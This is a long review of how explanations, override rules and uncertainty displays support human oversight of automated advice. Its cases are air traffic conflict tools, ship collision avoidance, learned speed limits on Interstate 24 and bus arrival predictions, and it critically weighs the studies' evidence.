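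The personal models probably account for much of the inconsistency. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each controller, so they built each one from patterns in that person's six attempts at a conflict. Most controllers had no stable pattern in which aircraft they turned or in which direction. In Italy's scenario A, controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the advice meant to match them. This shows that controllers' choices are hard to predict, but it is not evidence against matching. An earlier project, MUFASA, avoided the problem by giving 16 controllers disguised replays of their own solutions. Westin and colleagues recount that those controllers accepted the matching advice more often and responded to it faster.

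Matching advice to individual controllers also has drawbacks. MAHALO's tool always proposed turning one aircraft, although some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. CORDIS warns that personalised advice may push controllers towards solving a problem in a particular way.

The amount of information on the display had no significant main effect on any measure. The researchers had expected fuller displays to make controllers more favourable to the advice, but if anything, controllers were less favourable. The researchers' explanation is that a controller who can see the intended separation can also see that it differs from the one they prefer. To explore this, they split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual separation was to the one in the optimised advice. With the fullest display in Italy's scenario B, the closer group typically left the separation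 unchanged, while the other group changed it by a median of 2.57 miles.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than that one comparison suggests. Seven measures, two sites, two scenarios and three displays allow 84 comparisons between the groups. Eleven were significant, and about four would be expected by chance. One of the 11 contradicts the explanation, because the group with more distant preferences agreed more with the advice when using the plainest display in Italy's scenario A.

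MAHALO gives a good reason not to judge an explanation by how many people accept the advice. If a tool gives poor advice, a good explanation should make controllers accept it less often. The experiment couldn't test this directly, because every run contained one genuine conflict and no deliberately bad advice. In addition, the Italian controllers could change a proposal but not reject it outright.

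### Adding explanations to the radar screen

A second European project, ARTIMATION, presented advice with and without an explanation. Its conflict tool was a genetic algorithm, which searches for a solution without learning from past traffic. The algorithm scores many possible sets of flight paths on the duration of any conflict, the length of the paths and the number of turns, and then repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. Hurter and colleagues tested it with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to join control centres. (The paper's abstract reverses these numbers, but the results match 11 experts.)

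The simplest of the three displays, the "black box", showed the proposed paths, the smallest distance between aircraft, and the instructions in the order the controller should give them. The heat map added green areas where the algorithm had found safe paths and red areas where it had found conflicts. The storyboard presented the solution as a sequence of pictures, and also showed a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller delayed. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for 30 to 60 seconds, and then drew the solution they wanted.

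All 11 experts preferred the bare solution. Six of the 10 students wanted to use it in future, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. People who preferred the bare solution said it was easier to understand and let them decide sooner. Participants complained that the heat map covered important information on the radar screen.

People did not feel they understood the advice better when it came with an explanation. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts rated their understanding of how the tool had generated the advice at 4.0 with the bare solution, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. The students' ratings were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. The differences in the experts' ratings were not significant, but across the whole sample, people rated their understanding significantly higher with the bare solution than with the storyboard. In recordings of brain activity, the experts' immediate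 reaction to the storyboard appeared more favourable than their answers, but this difference was not significant.

The experts had little training with the new displays, and the bare solution looked most like the tools they already used. It also gave them a good deal of information, including where each aircraft should turn, so their preference for it doesn't mean they wanted none. But they had up to a minute to study a single conflict, with no other traffic to manage, and controllers at work would often have less time for a storyboard.

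Most participants saw little use for the advice when only two aircraft were in conflict. They thought the solution alone might help with three or more, but considered the heat map and storyboard less useful in complex situations because these took longer to read. Several thought detailed explanations would be more useful in training. Two warned that trainees who started using the tool too early might copy it before developing their own strategies. Participants also feared that controllers who came to trust such a tool would carry out its suggestions without checking them (automation bias).

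ARTIMATION's other tool used machine learning to forecast take-off delays. Nine people took part in its evaluation, according to CORDIS's *Transparent Artificial Intelligence and Automation to Air Traffic Management Systems*. The project explained the forecasts with SHAP, LIME and DALEX, using charts with red bars for factors that increased the delay and green bars for factors that reduced it. Fennedy and colleagues report that controllers preferred DALEX but criticised all three because the charts did not show why the chosen factors mattered to their work. Such a chart may serve development explainability, since an engineer could use it to check which inputs the model depends on, but operational explainability has to help a controller decide what to do about the delay.

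### When controllers want reasons

Fennedy and colleagues, most of them at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, first asked controllers whether they needed explanations. They interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries, who had an average of 7.8 years' experience. Each session lasted between 2 and 3.5 hours. The controllers imagined managing a busy sector when an AI tool detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then asked whether they would need an explanation to achieve each of 11 goals they might have at that moment or afterwards.

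| Goal or situation | Controllers wanting an explanation, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Writing a report | 8 |
| Justifying a decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning from the tool | 6 |
| Seeing why similar conflicts received different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Improving the advice slightly | 4 |
| Considering the effect on another sector | 4 |
| Doubting whether to trust a new tool | 1, and 2 on demand |
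| Agreeing with the advice | 0, and 1 on demand |

The controllers also wanted explanations when advice might be unsafe or biased, for example if the tool kept giving priority to whichever of two equally urgent aircraft was flying higher.

With eight people, the larger differences in this table are informative but the smaller ones aren't. The researchers recruited the participants online, so they were not a random sample. Even if they had been, "eight out of eight" would be compatible with anything from 63% to 100% of all controllers wanting an explanation, and "four out of eight" with anything from 16% to 84%. The contrast between writing a report and agreeing with the advice would probably appear in a larger study too, but the difference between six and four is too small to rely on.

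The controllers also ranked the goals by importance. Safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, while reports and communication with supervisors came last, at 9.25 and 9.5. This suggests that controllers most often wanted explanations for the tasks they considered least important. But the rankings did not differ statistically significantly across the 11 goals (p = 0.098), so the order is tentative. Controllers described the two lowest-ranked goals as administrative work that a tool could make quicker.

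Explanations written for reports may also have a different purpose from those that help someone decide. Two controllers said that an AI tool "could write it in a way that protects me". A controller facing an inquiry might welcome that, but an investigator needs a record of the information the tool and the controller had at the time. A tool that drafts a justification afterwards should therefore keep the justification separate from that record.

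Half of the eight controllers wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the tool, which is when an explanation might prevent a mistake. One said it could completely change their decision, while another usually did not need one after rejecting the advice. When they doubted the tool itself, five of the eight thought explanations unnecessary, and one of these five expected that distrust would make people sceptical of the explanation too. An explanation is therefore unlikely to persuade controllers to trust a tool they already distrust, and they would first need experience of it working well.

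Controllers wanted very different explanations during and after live work. For live traffic, one suggested a "Why?" button that would show a short text or highlight the relevant aircraft on the radar screen. Others wanted to switch explanations on and off, or to preview the result of accepting the advice. A few keywords would be enough, for example to identify the aircraft given a new heading and the one it would avoid. One controller preferred text or pictures to speech, which is easy to mishear. For a tool they did not yet trust, the same controller wanted the explanation at least two to three minutes before a conflict alert.

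After the event, controllers wanted more detail, attached to a radar playback so they could see the surrounding traffic. Two of them considered explanations of unusual advice more important at this stage than during live work. ARTIMATION's participants similarly wanted tools on demand during operations and fuller explanations for training.

Fennedy and colleagues recommend an explanation that controllers can question, as trainees question an instructor. They see potential in conversational software, partly because six of the eight participants already used tools such as ChatGPT in their private lives. Private use is weak evidence for giving controllers a chat window while they handle live traffic, especially as several controllers stressed how little time they have.

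In the interviews, controllers described what they expect to want from an imagined tool, which does not show whether they would make better decisions with it. The two European projects provide little evidence on that question either. MAHALO measured how controllers rated and altered the advice, and ARTIMATION used questionnaires to measure work performance. To find out whether explanations improve decisions, researchers would have to include some unsafe advice and compare how often controllers accepted it with and without the explanation. They would also need to count how often the explanation led controllers to reject good advice, and time each decision.

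### Comparing one manoeuvre with another

None of the three aviation studies tested a display built mainly around contrastive explanations, although ARTIMATION's storyboard included an alternative solution. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried this approach in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* with ship's officers, who do a similar job when they supervise automatic collision avoidance. The software proposes a change of course or speed, and the officer approves it or takes control.

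The planner in this study is an optimiser, not a machine-learning model. It gives each possible manoeuvre a total cost, which is the sum of seven separate costs for matters such as collision risk, breaking the rules of navigation and leaving the planned course. The explanation compares the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative by finding the component with the largest saving:

saving = cost of the alternative − cost of the proposal.

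In an invented example, a planner gives a turn to starboard penalties of 2 for collision risk and 3 for leaving the course, and gives staying on course 9 and 0 respectively. The totals are 5 and 9, so the planner proposes the turn. The turn's collision-risk penalty is 7 lower, so the officer reads how far from the other vessel each manoeuvre would pass. This explanation is possible because the planner already keeps a list of meaningful penalties. A neural network usually has no such list, so its designers would have to find the reason for its choice in some other way.

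Four experienced officers watched videos of four simulated encounters and decided whether to accept the manoeuvres proposed by the software. The software explained each proposal by comparing it with the original route and one alternative. The officers rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, but were less sure that they contained enough information to make a decision. Their answers also suggested that the explanations increased their workload. Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

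One officer ignored the explanation in the first encounter because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought that explanations could be useful with several ships and might shorten reaction times. ARTIMATION's participants had said the opposite about complex conflicts. One possible reason is that the officers read a short comparison beside the map, while the controllers had coloured areas over the radar picture or a series of images. The officers could also pause and rewind the video, so the study did not test whether they would have time to read the explanations at sea.

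Jose and colleagues acknowledge that the favourable ratings may partly reflect novelty. They report no trials without explanations, so their results cannot show whether the comparisons changed anyone's decision. The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, with two ships approaching head-on. In those three cases, the officers refused because they wanted to contact the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that would break a navigation rule.

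The planner's seven costs did not include contact with other ships, so comparing those costs could not address the officers' reason for refusing. The method also selects only from the costs on which the proposal beats the alternative, which makes every explanation an argument for accepting the proposal. Officers supervising the system need to notice bad proposals too, so they should also see the largest cost on which the alternative would have been better.

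## Learned speed limits on Interstate 24 in Tennessee

Software sets the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro. It can change the limit on each of 67 overhead gantries every 30 seconds, which comes to 134 decisions a minute. Nobody could review each decision before it takes effect, as an air traffic controller can with a proposed turn, so the road's operators depend on fixed rules that correct the software's choices before they appear on a sign.

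Variable speed limits warn drivers of a queue ahead so that they slow down gradually. Most follow rules written by engineers, as did the first system on Interstate 24, which went live in June 2023. On 8 March 2024, Vanderbilt University and the Tennessee Department of Transportation replaced it with controllers that had learned by trial and reward in a traffic simulator, a method called reinforcement learning. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first field deployment of its kind.

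### Learning in a simulator

Each controller has five inputs: the traffic speed and occupancy at its own radar sensor, the same two readings for the next controller upstream, and the proposed speed limit of the next controller downstream. It then selects a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. All 67 controllers use the same policy, the learned function that turns inputs into a choice of limit.

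During training, the simulator scored every choice with a reward made of three weighted parts:

reward = w_a × adaptability + w_s × safety + w_m × mobility.

The adaptability part of the reward penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety part favours limits that step down smoothly before the end of a queue, and the mobility part favours a high limit when traffic allows one. Training adjusts the policy to earn the largest total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. The weights on the three parts determine how much delay to accept for an earlier warning, much as the ratio of two costs determines an alert threshold. However, an operator can't adjust the weights during a shift, because changing them requires retraining the policy.

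The researchers trained eight controllers on a simulated seven-mile stretch where a busy slip road caused a queue. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, but that these drivers would also slow the cars behind them. They then tested the policy on a simulation of the full 17 miles, with 34 controllers in the westbound direction. *MARVEL* (Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues, 2023) first reported these tests, in which traffic moved better and speeds varied less than under the rule-based algorithm. This advantage has been shown only in simulation, because the field study compared the two algorithms' warnings but not their effect on traffic flow.

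### From a radar reading to a sign

Four rules limit what the policy can put on a sign:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Step-down | Rules out any limit more than 10 mph above the next sign downstream |
| Speed matching | Moves a choice of 30, or of 70 in dense traffic, closer to the measured speed |
| Maximum | Lowers the limit to the highest allowed on that stretch |
| Debounce | Lowers a sign that is higher than both its neighbours, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50 |

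In an invented example, the radar for a gantry half a mile before a queue measures an average speed of 52 mph over the last 90 seconds. The software works from the far end of the road towards the approaching traffic, so it has already chosen 30 mph for the next sign downstream. The step-down rule therefore removes 50, 60 and 70 from the options before the policy chooses.

Suppose the policy picks 30 mph. Traffic at this sign is still moving at 52, so the speed-matching rule takes the lower of 40 (10 above the limit on the next sign downstream) and 60 (the measured speed rounded up to the next ten). The resulting 40 becomes an input for the next controller upstream, which can then show at most 50. After working through every sign in that direction, the software applies the maximum and debounce rules, and 40 passes both. SmartWay CS, the department's traffic-management software, checks the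 limits again and posts them. Drivers approaching the queue may see 60, 50, 40 and 30 in turn.

The 10 mph step comes from the national manual on traffic signs. The traffic management centre asked for limits close to actual speeds, partly so that staff could explain them easily to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more unusual strategies for breaking up stop-and-go waves. The department may have given up some performance, but a driver who wants to know why the sign shows 40 can usually get a true answer (traffic ahead is slow) without anyone examining the neural network.

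Operators can affect the speed limits by recording incidents and by setting a lower maximum, for instance during roadworks. The third rule then applies that maximum to every later decision. Zhang and colleagues describe no control for overriding a single sign and no fallback mode. Engineers have more chances to intervene, because each new version runs on live data for about a month without controlling the signs and then has to pass acceptance tests. The team had released 16 versions by December 2024.

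### How often the rules overrode the policy

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controlled the signs up to 98% of the time, counting only gantries with a maximum of 70 mph. The table, calculated from their results, shows the share of decisions that a rule changed during the first six months.

| Direction and time | All gantries | Gantries with a 70 mph maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Westbound, whole day | 18.7% | 1.6% |
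| Westbound, peak hours | 21.6% | 7.0% |
| Eastbound, whole day | 12.6% | 2.4% |
| Eastbound, peak hours | 15.6% | 13.5% |

Much of the difference between the columns is harmless. Six gantries in each direction have a lower maximum, which the training did not include, so the policy chooses 70 on an empty road and the rule reduces it. The peak-hour figures matter more, because for most of the day traffic flows freely and the policy's choice of 70 needs no correction. In the eastbound peak, when drivers most need the signs, the rules changed about one decision in seven even on gantries without the lower maximum, nearly always to match the measured speed.

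These percentages also leave out the step-down rule. The rule removes options before the policy chooses, so the researchers count the result as the policy's own decision. The percentages therefore can't show how often the network would have broken the 10 mph limit without the rule.

An override rate is also not an error rate. If a queue forms between two sensors, a row of signs showing 70 can satisfy all four rules without triggering an override. The rules can also spread a mistake. If one faulty radar unit reports slow traffic and its sign drops to 30, the next three signs upstream can show no more than 40, 50 and 60, and drivers slow down unnecessarily over a mile and a half. The rules make the limits orderly, but they depend on the same radar as the policy, so they don't provide an independent check on whether a queue exists.

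### Warnings measured in the field

On a 4.2-mile stretch of the road, 276 high-definition cameras track individual vehicles. Zhang and colleagues used them to test the warnings at seven westbound gantries on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. They calculated the paths of virtual cars through the recorded traffic. If a car's speed fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have shown 30 as the car passed. The detection rate is the share of these cases in which it did. A warning was false if the car's speed then stayed above 40 mph, and the false discovery rate is the share of warnings that were false.

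| Controller and test data | Detection rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, tested with cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based, tested with cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned, tested with roadside radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned, using camera data as input, tested with cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |

The learned controllers gave substantially more correct warnings without giving more false ones. When the researchers tested the controllers with the same radar data that the controllers use, the detection rate looked nearly ten points higher than in the camera data (third row). Most roads have no such cameras, so other road authorities would see only the higher rate and could overestimate how well their controllers work.

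The test found a low false discovery rate during rush hours, when queues are common, but the rate would probably be higher at quieter times. The test measured whether the signs gave a warning, not whether drivers slowed down.

A second test used 546 episodes of unusual congestion, such as those that follow a crash, which the researchers had identified by hand from radar plots. The learned controllers responded within a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the rule-based algorithm. The traffic management centre's records of these events, where they existed, dated from more than nine minutes after the start. Some staff now treat an unexpected drop in the speed limits as an incident alert and turn a camera towards it, a use the system's designers did not plan. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of these drops occurred without an incident. If a high share did, staff could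 face the alert overload that English control rooms experienced.

### Crashes and journey times

The evidence on crashes is weaker. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before variable limits began in June 2023 with the year after. They counted crashes that appeared both in the centre's records and as congestion on the radar, and split them by whether the nearest sign was showing a lowered limit. For the earlier year, when there were no signs, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out what limits it would have set.

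| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Limit lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 |
| Limit at its maximum | 23.6 | 26.5 |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a 26% reduction in the crash rate, but crashes under lowered limits fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. The 26% figure adds that fall to a 12% rise in crashes at other times, which the researchers treat as an indication of what would have happened without the system. The total number of crashes hardly changed, although traffic grew by 6.6%. The 14% fall is also small enough that it could have arisen by chance. The halving of secondary crashes, those that follow an earlier crash, is harder to dismiss.

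None of these results isolate the effect of the learned controllers, which ran for only the last three and a half months of that year, after the rule-based algorithm had run for the rest. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless, in its headline, credits the AI system with the 14% reduction. Better warnings may well prevent more crashes, but showing this would require comparing crashes under the two algorithms.

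In a separate evaluation of the variable speed limits and lane signs, Gu and Han (2025) of the University of Tennessee found that rear-end crashes fell by 14.0% and secondary crashes by 13.8%. Their paper, *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, also did not isolate the effect of the learned policy. They found that peak congestion began 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer, probably because of the system's cautious settings. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor Reduced Overall* (2026), the average westbound journey lengthened from 26 minutes to 32.5 before levelling off. Westbound traffic had grown by about 10%, so the signs may account for only part of the delay.

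The state's own report, the Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025), is more favourable. It found almost no change in travel times and a benefit of $4.98 for every dollar spent. Gu and Han estimated a return of $1.13 per dollar for the wider corridor project, assuming a shorter service life and a higher discount rate. They also warned that commuters may get used to ignoring the signs if the police do not enforce the limits.

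### Oversight without approving each action

The Tennessee system combines several kinds of human oversight. According to the Tennessee Department of Transportation, the software posts speed limits by itself, while the lane signs depend on a technician entering a closure. The software can also recommend diversion routes and new traffic-signal timings. Van Geffen (2022), in *System architecture for AI-enabled corridor management*, had proposed that AI suggest incident response plans to operators.

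Requiring an operator's approval makes sense for a diversion, which is rare, affects other towns' streets and leaves some time for thought. The operator needs that time, as well as evidence independent of the recommendation. Requiring approval for 134 speed limits a minute would only encourage automation bias, because the operator would have to approve them without checking.

With prior limits, most of the work comes earlier, when engineers and managers have to foresee which outputs would be unacceptable and write rules against them. The operator has to keep the rules' inputs up to date, for example by removing a maximum speed for roadworks when the work ends, and notice situations that the rules do not cover. This takes less effort per decision than approving each one, but it is hard to stay alert for a failure that seldom happens.

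A fallback is a simpler arrangement that the system returns to when something goes wrong. On Interstate 24, the old rule-based algorithm is an obvious candidate, and it ran silently alongside the learned one during the June 2024 tests. It would not help if the radar failed, because it uses the same sensors. Showing the maximum limit everywhere would need no sensors, but it would remove the warnings for any queue already on the road. Operators therefore need to know both when to switch and what drivers will see afterwards.

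The override rate could be one trigger for an investigation. In the eastbound peak, the policy made 86.5% of the decisions on ordinary gantries, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, so a day when that share fell below about 77% would be unusual enough to investigate. A single threshold for all hours would work badly, because an override rate that is normal in the peak would be alarming at midnight.

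### When a limit looks wrong

An operator may see a sign showing 40 above an apparently empty road for several reasons. There may be a queue beyond the camera's view, or a radar unit may have failed. The step-down rule may be responding to a sign further on, somebody may have left an old maximum in place, or the policy may have produced a poor limit. Each cause calls for a different response. A feature attribution that gave most weight to low measured speed would not show whether the measurement was right.

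A record of the decision would be more useful. It could show the sensor readings, the neighbouring limits, the policy's choice and any rule that changed it, next to a camera image. It should also mark estimated readings, because the software fills gaps in the radar data by interpolation. The algorithm already produces all these values, and Zhang and colleagues have published a recording of one morning peak with the inputs and outputs of each step. The displays can be simple. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams Before Initiating Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support* (2026) reports that even rudimentary dashboards helped the project with monitoring and operational decisions.

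Such a record explains how the sign came to show 40. An operator thinking of changing the speed also needs some idea of what would happen if they did.

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) proposes a method, SPOT, for showing this for learned controllers, and demonstrates it on the traffic signals at one simulated junction. Every five seconds, the controller chooses which of four groups of traffic movements gets a green light. SPOT samples 100 choices from the controller's policy and simulates the result of each different choice. It repeats this from every resulting state until it has looked three decisions, or 15 seconds, ahead.

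SPOT compares two paths from this tree of possible futures, the one the policy ranks highest and the one that starts with its second choice. The six measures it uses include queue lengths, rewards (based on changes in waiting time) and the controller's estimate of how well things will go. It discards weak trends, adds up the remaining evidence and displays TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE with a short paragraph of reasons. This contrastive explanation covers a period of time, whereas SHAP covers a single moment.

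In the demonstration, a stationary vehicle blocks a northbound lane for ten minutes, too far back for the junction's sensors to register the queue. The controller's inputs and every state in SPOT's tree still indicate light traffic. At step 122, SPOT displays INTERVENE and proposes a different green phase that should reduce waiting. At step 172, with the lane still blocked, it displays TRUST. Gozlan and Goldman argue that SPOT picks up the later effects of a disruption that SHAP misses, although it does not detect the blockage itself.

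The timing makes this hard to accept as evidence. The blockage begins at step 120, and the INTERVENE label comes ten seconds later, before a queue has had much time to form. The TRUST label comes more than four minutes into the blockage. The paper doesn't count the labels before and during the disruption or report a matching run without it, so the INTERVENE label may have had nothing to do with the stationary vehicle. An operator could also misread TRUST as meaning that the road is normal, when it means only that the controller's first choice looks better than its second.

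SPOT can also miss some of the same things as the controller. It samples its alternatives from the controller's policy, so an action with a 1% probability would be missing from 100 samples about 37% of the time, even if it were the right one. In a real control room, the simulator would include a stationary car only if a sensor or a person had reported it. Using SPOT on Interstate 24 would also be difficult in practice, because Tennessee chose its system partly to avoid detailed traffic simulation, which it considered expensive and too slow.

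Gozlan and Goldman did not test SPOT with operators, leaving user studies for future work. Like tests of advice for air traffic controllers, those studies would need to include some bad choices.

### What road agencies need

In May 2026, the National Operations Center of Excellence (NOCoE), which supports American road operators, held a two-day exchange for 20 transport agencies and national partner organisations in Sacramento, hosted by California's transport department. At an online meeting the year before, 43 practitioners from 28 agencies had discussed current uses of AI and how to expand them, according to NOCoE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support TSMO Organizations* (2025). NOCoE's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* states that by the Sacramento meeting, the discussion had moved on from whether and why to use AI to how to set it up, pay for it, write contracts for it, govern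 it and staff it.

The U.S. Department of Transportation offers some help with these questions. It has checklists that agencies can use to assess their readiness, and it has announced a webinar and a peer exchange on buying AI.

An agency that uses learned speed limits has to decide who may change a rule, release a new version or switch to a fallback, and staff on every shift have to know who that is. Contracts determine who can check the results. Gu and Han found that outside consultants and contractors managed much of Interstate 24's operational data, which made independent evaluation harder, and they recommended a central system for sharing it. A contract could require the supplier to hand over the sensor readings, the policy's outputs and every override.

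Staffing may be the hardest need to meet. In Tennessee, a university team built the controllers. It also tests each new version for a month and watches a copy of the live system for faults. An agency without such a partner would have to hire people who can do this work or pay the supplier to check its own product.

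## Bus arrival predictions for passengers

Passengers who read on a phone that the bus will come in 11 minutes still have to decide when to leave for the stop, whereas drivers who see a speed limit know what they are supposed to do. The bus may come earlier or later than predicted, so passengers risk missing it or having to wait at the stop.

*When (ish) is My Bus?*, a 2016 design study by Kay, Kola and colleagues, surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that shows live arrival predictions. They mostly used it to work out when to start walking, how long they would wait if they left now, and whether they had time to do something else first. They also wanted information the app did not show, such as the chance that a prediction would change unexpectedly. One had stayed at home because the app showed a delay, then missed the bus when it came on time.

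A single predicted arrival time doesn't show passengers how much the actual time could vary, or take into account how much risk of missing the bus they will accept. If two buses are both predicted to arrive in 11 minutes, but the first will almost certainly come in 10 to 12 minutes and the second could come in anywhere from 5 to 18, a careful passenger should leave much earlier for the second. Acceptable risk also depends on the trip, since someone going to a job interview will accept a smaller chance of missing the bus than someone going to the shops.

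### When to reach the stop

Suppose that each minute of waiting costs a passenger w, and that missing the bus costs M in total, including the wait for the next one. F(t) is the probability that the bus has gone by time t, and f(t) is the probability per minute that it comes at that moment. If the passenger plans to reach the stop slightly later than t, by a short time dt, two things change:

- The passenger saves w × dt of waiting if the bus has not yet gone, which has probability 1 − F(t).
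- The passenger loses M if the bus comes during that short time, which has probability f(t) × dt.

The gain and the loss balance when w × (1 − F(t)) = M × f(t), or

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = w / M.

The left side is the hazard rate, the chance per minute that the bus comes now, given that it has not come yet. If it rises steadily, the passenger should keep postponing until it reaches w/M. A ratio of two losses determines the probability at which to act, as it does for an alert threshold.

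For a passenger for whom missing the bus is as bad as a 30-minute wait, the critical hazard rate is 1/30, or 3.3% per minute. For a wheelchair user whose next accessible bus is much later, missing this one might be as bad as a 60-minute wait, which halves the rate to 1.7% per minute.

An invented forecast has 50 equally likely arrival times. The number of arrivals in each minute, from the sixth to the eighteenth, is 1, 1, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The average is 11 minutes, which is what an ordinary app might show. The table gives the expected loss in minutes of waiting, assuming that each arrival falls in the middle of its minute.

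| Passenger reaches the stop at | Chance the bus comes in the next minute, if it has not gone | Expected wait for this bus | Total cost if M = 30 | Total cost if M = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 in 50 (2.0%) | 6.1 | 6.1 | **6.1** |
| 6 minutes | 1 in 49 (2.0%) | 5.1 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| 7 minutes | 3 in 48 (6.3%) | 4.1 | **5.3** | 6.5 |
| 8 minutes | 5 in 45 (11.1%) | 3.2 | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| 11 minutes | 7 in 23 (30.4%) | 1.1 | 17.3 | 33.5 |

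The passenger with M = 30 should arrive at the stop at minute 7, just before the hazard rate rises above 3.3%, and accept a 4% chance of missing the bus. The passenger with M = 60 should arrive at minute 5. A passenger who arrived at the predicted 11 minutes would miss the bus more than half the time.

A short text would not serve both passengers either. In this forecast, the bus has a 90% chance of coming in 8 minutes or later. But reaching the stop at minute 8 is too late for both passengers, and it is much worse for the one with M = 60 than for the other.

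### Dots on a phone screen

Kay and colleagues designed a display, the quantile dotplot, that would let passengers apply their own tolerance for risk. It would show the 50 arrivals in the example as 50 dots stacked along a timeline. The software takes the dots from evenly spaced points in the forecast distribution instead of sampling them at random, so the same forecast always produces the same picture. A passenger willing to miss the bus 3 times in 50 counts three dots from the left and plans to be at the stop by the time the third dot marks.

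The designers kept the predicted minute because people often only glance at the app. In early versions they put it at the right-hand edge of the screen, as OneBusAway did, but concluded that this made the uncertainty too easy to ignore. They moved it onto the distribution so that anyone looking at the minute would also see the spread.

Kay and colleagues tested how well 541 participants, about 90% of them OneBusAway users, could read four displays: a smooth density curve, a row of 50 stripes, and dotplots with 20 and 100 dots. Participants judged, for example, the chance that a bus would come within 10 minutes. Their answers varied least with 20 dots, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points when the true probability was 50%. These answers were about 1.15 times more precise than those with the density curve, an improvement of only one to three percentage points. With 100 dots,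 participants did no better than with the curve, perhaps because they were unwilling to count so many. They were also more confident with 20 dots, although they found the density curve more attractive.

### Paying people to catch a simulated bus

Reading a probability correctly is only part of choosing when to leave. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) analysed the choices of 408 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person used one type of display in one scenario for up to 40 trials. In each trial, the person chose when to reach the stop, and the software then drew a bus arrival time from the forecast distribution and showed them what they had won or lost.

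In one scenario, the participant was watching television before catching a bus to brunch with friends. Participants earned 8 coins for each minute at home and 14 for each minute at brunch, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. Waiting a minute at the stop instead of at home therefore left them 22 coins worse off. The other scenarios, about leaving a festival and a museum, used different values. The researchers derived the payoffs from a survey of 10 regular bus riders. Participants received $1.25 plus a bonus of $0.96 to $2.40, based on their coins.

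The control group saw a single predicted minute. Three groups read a sentence giving the time at or after which the bus had a 60%, 85% or 99% chance of arriving. The other displays were an interval plot, a density curve with or without an interval, a cumulative curve showing the chance of still catching the bus, and dotplots with 20 or 50 dots. The researchers scored each choice by dividing its expected payoff by that of the best possible choice, which removed the effect of luck.

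By the last trial, people who saw 50 dots earned an average of 97% of the best possible payoff (95% interval: 95% to 98%), 5 percentage points more than the control group (interval: 2 to 8 points). Individuals were also more consistent with 50 dots, with a standard deviation 4 points lower. The cumulative curve and the 20-dot plot did nearly as well. The results for text were less predictable. People who saw the 60% or 99% sentence improved with practice, but those who saw the 85% sentence hardly improved.

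OneBusAway labels buses as late or early compared with the timetable. In pilot tests, some participants treated this label as a sign of how uncertain the forecast was. The forecast already allowed for the lateness, so the label gave them no extra help in deciding, and the researchers removed it.

In the pilot, people performed similarly with and without a predicted minute beside the distribution, so Fernandes and colleagues analysed the two versions together. An experiment by Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) on other kinds of decision gives some reason for caution. Adding averages to uncertainty displays slightly biased people's estimates and choices, as if they were paying less attention to the spread.

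### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

A score of 97% has to be judged against how well someone could do without the display. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, calculated the payoff for an ideal decision-maker who ignores the display and goes to the stop at the same well-chosen time in every trial. That payoff was 92.1% of the best possible in the brunch scenario, 90.1% in the festival scenario and 96.4% in the museum scenario.

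Averaged over the three scenarios, a passenger who ignored the display and always went at the best fixed time would therefore earn about 93%, so perfect use of the display could add only about 7 percentage points. The control group did no better than this baseline, scoring about 92%. The 50-dot group's 97% covers a little over half of the 7-point gap. The comparison makes the 97% less impressive, but it makes the 5-point advantage over the control group more impressive, because that is a large share of what any display could have added. These figures are approximate because Wu and colleagues could not exactly reproduce the payoffs in the original analysis.

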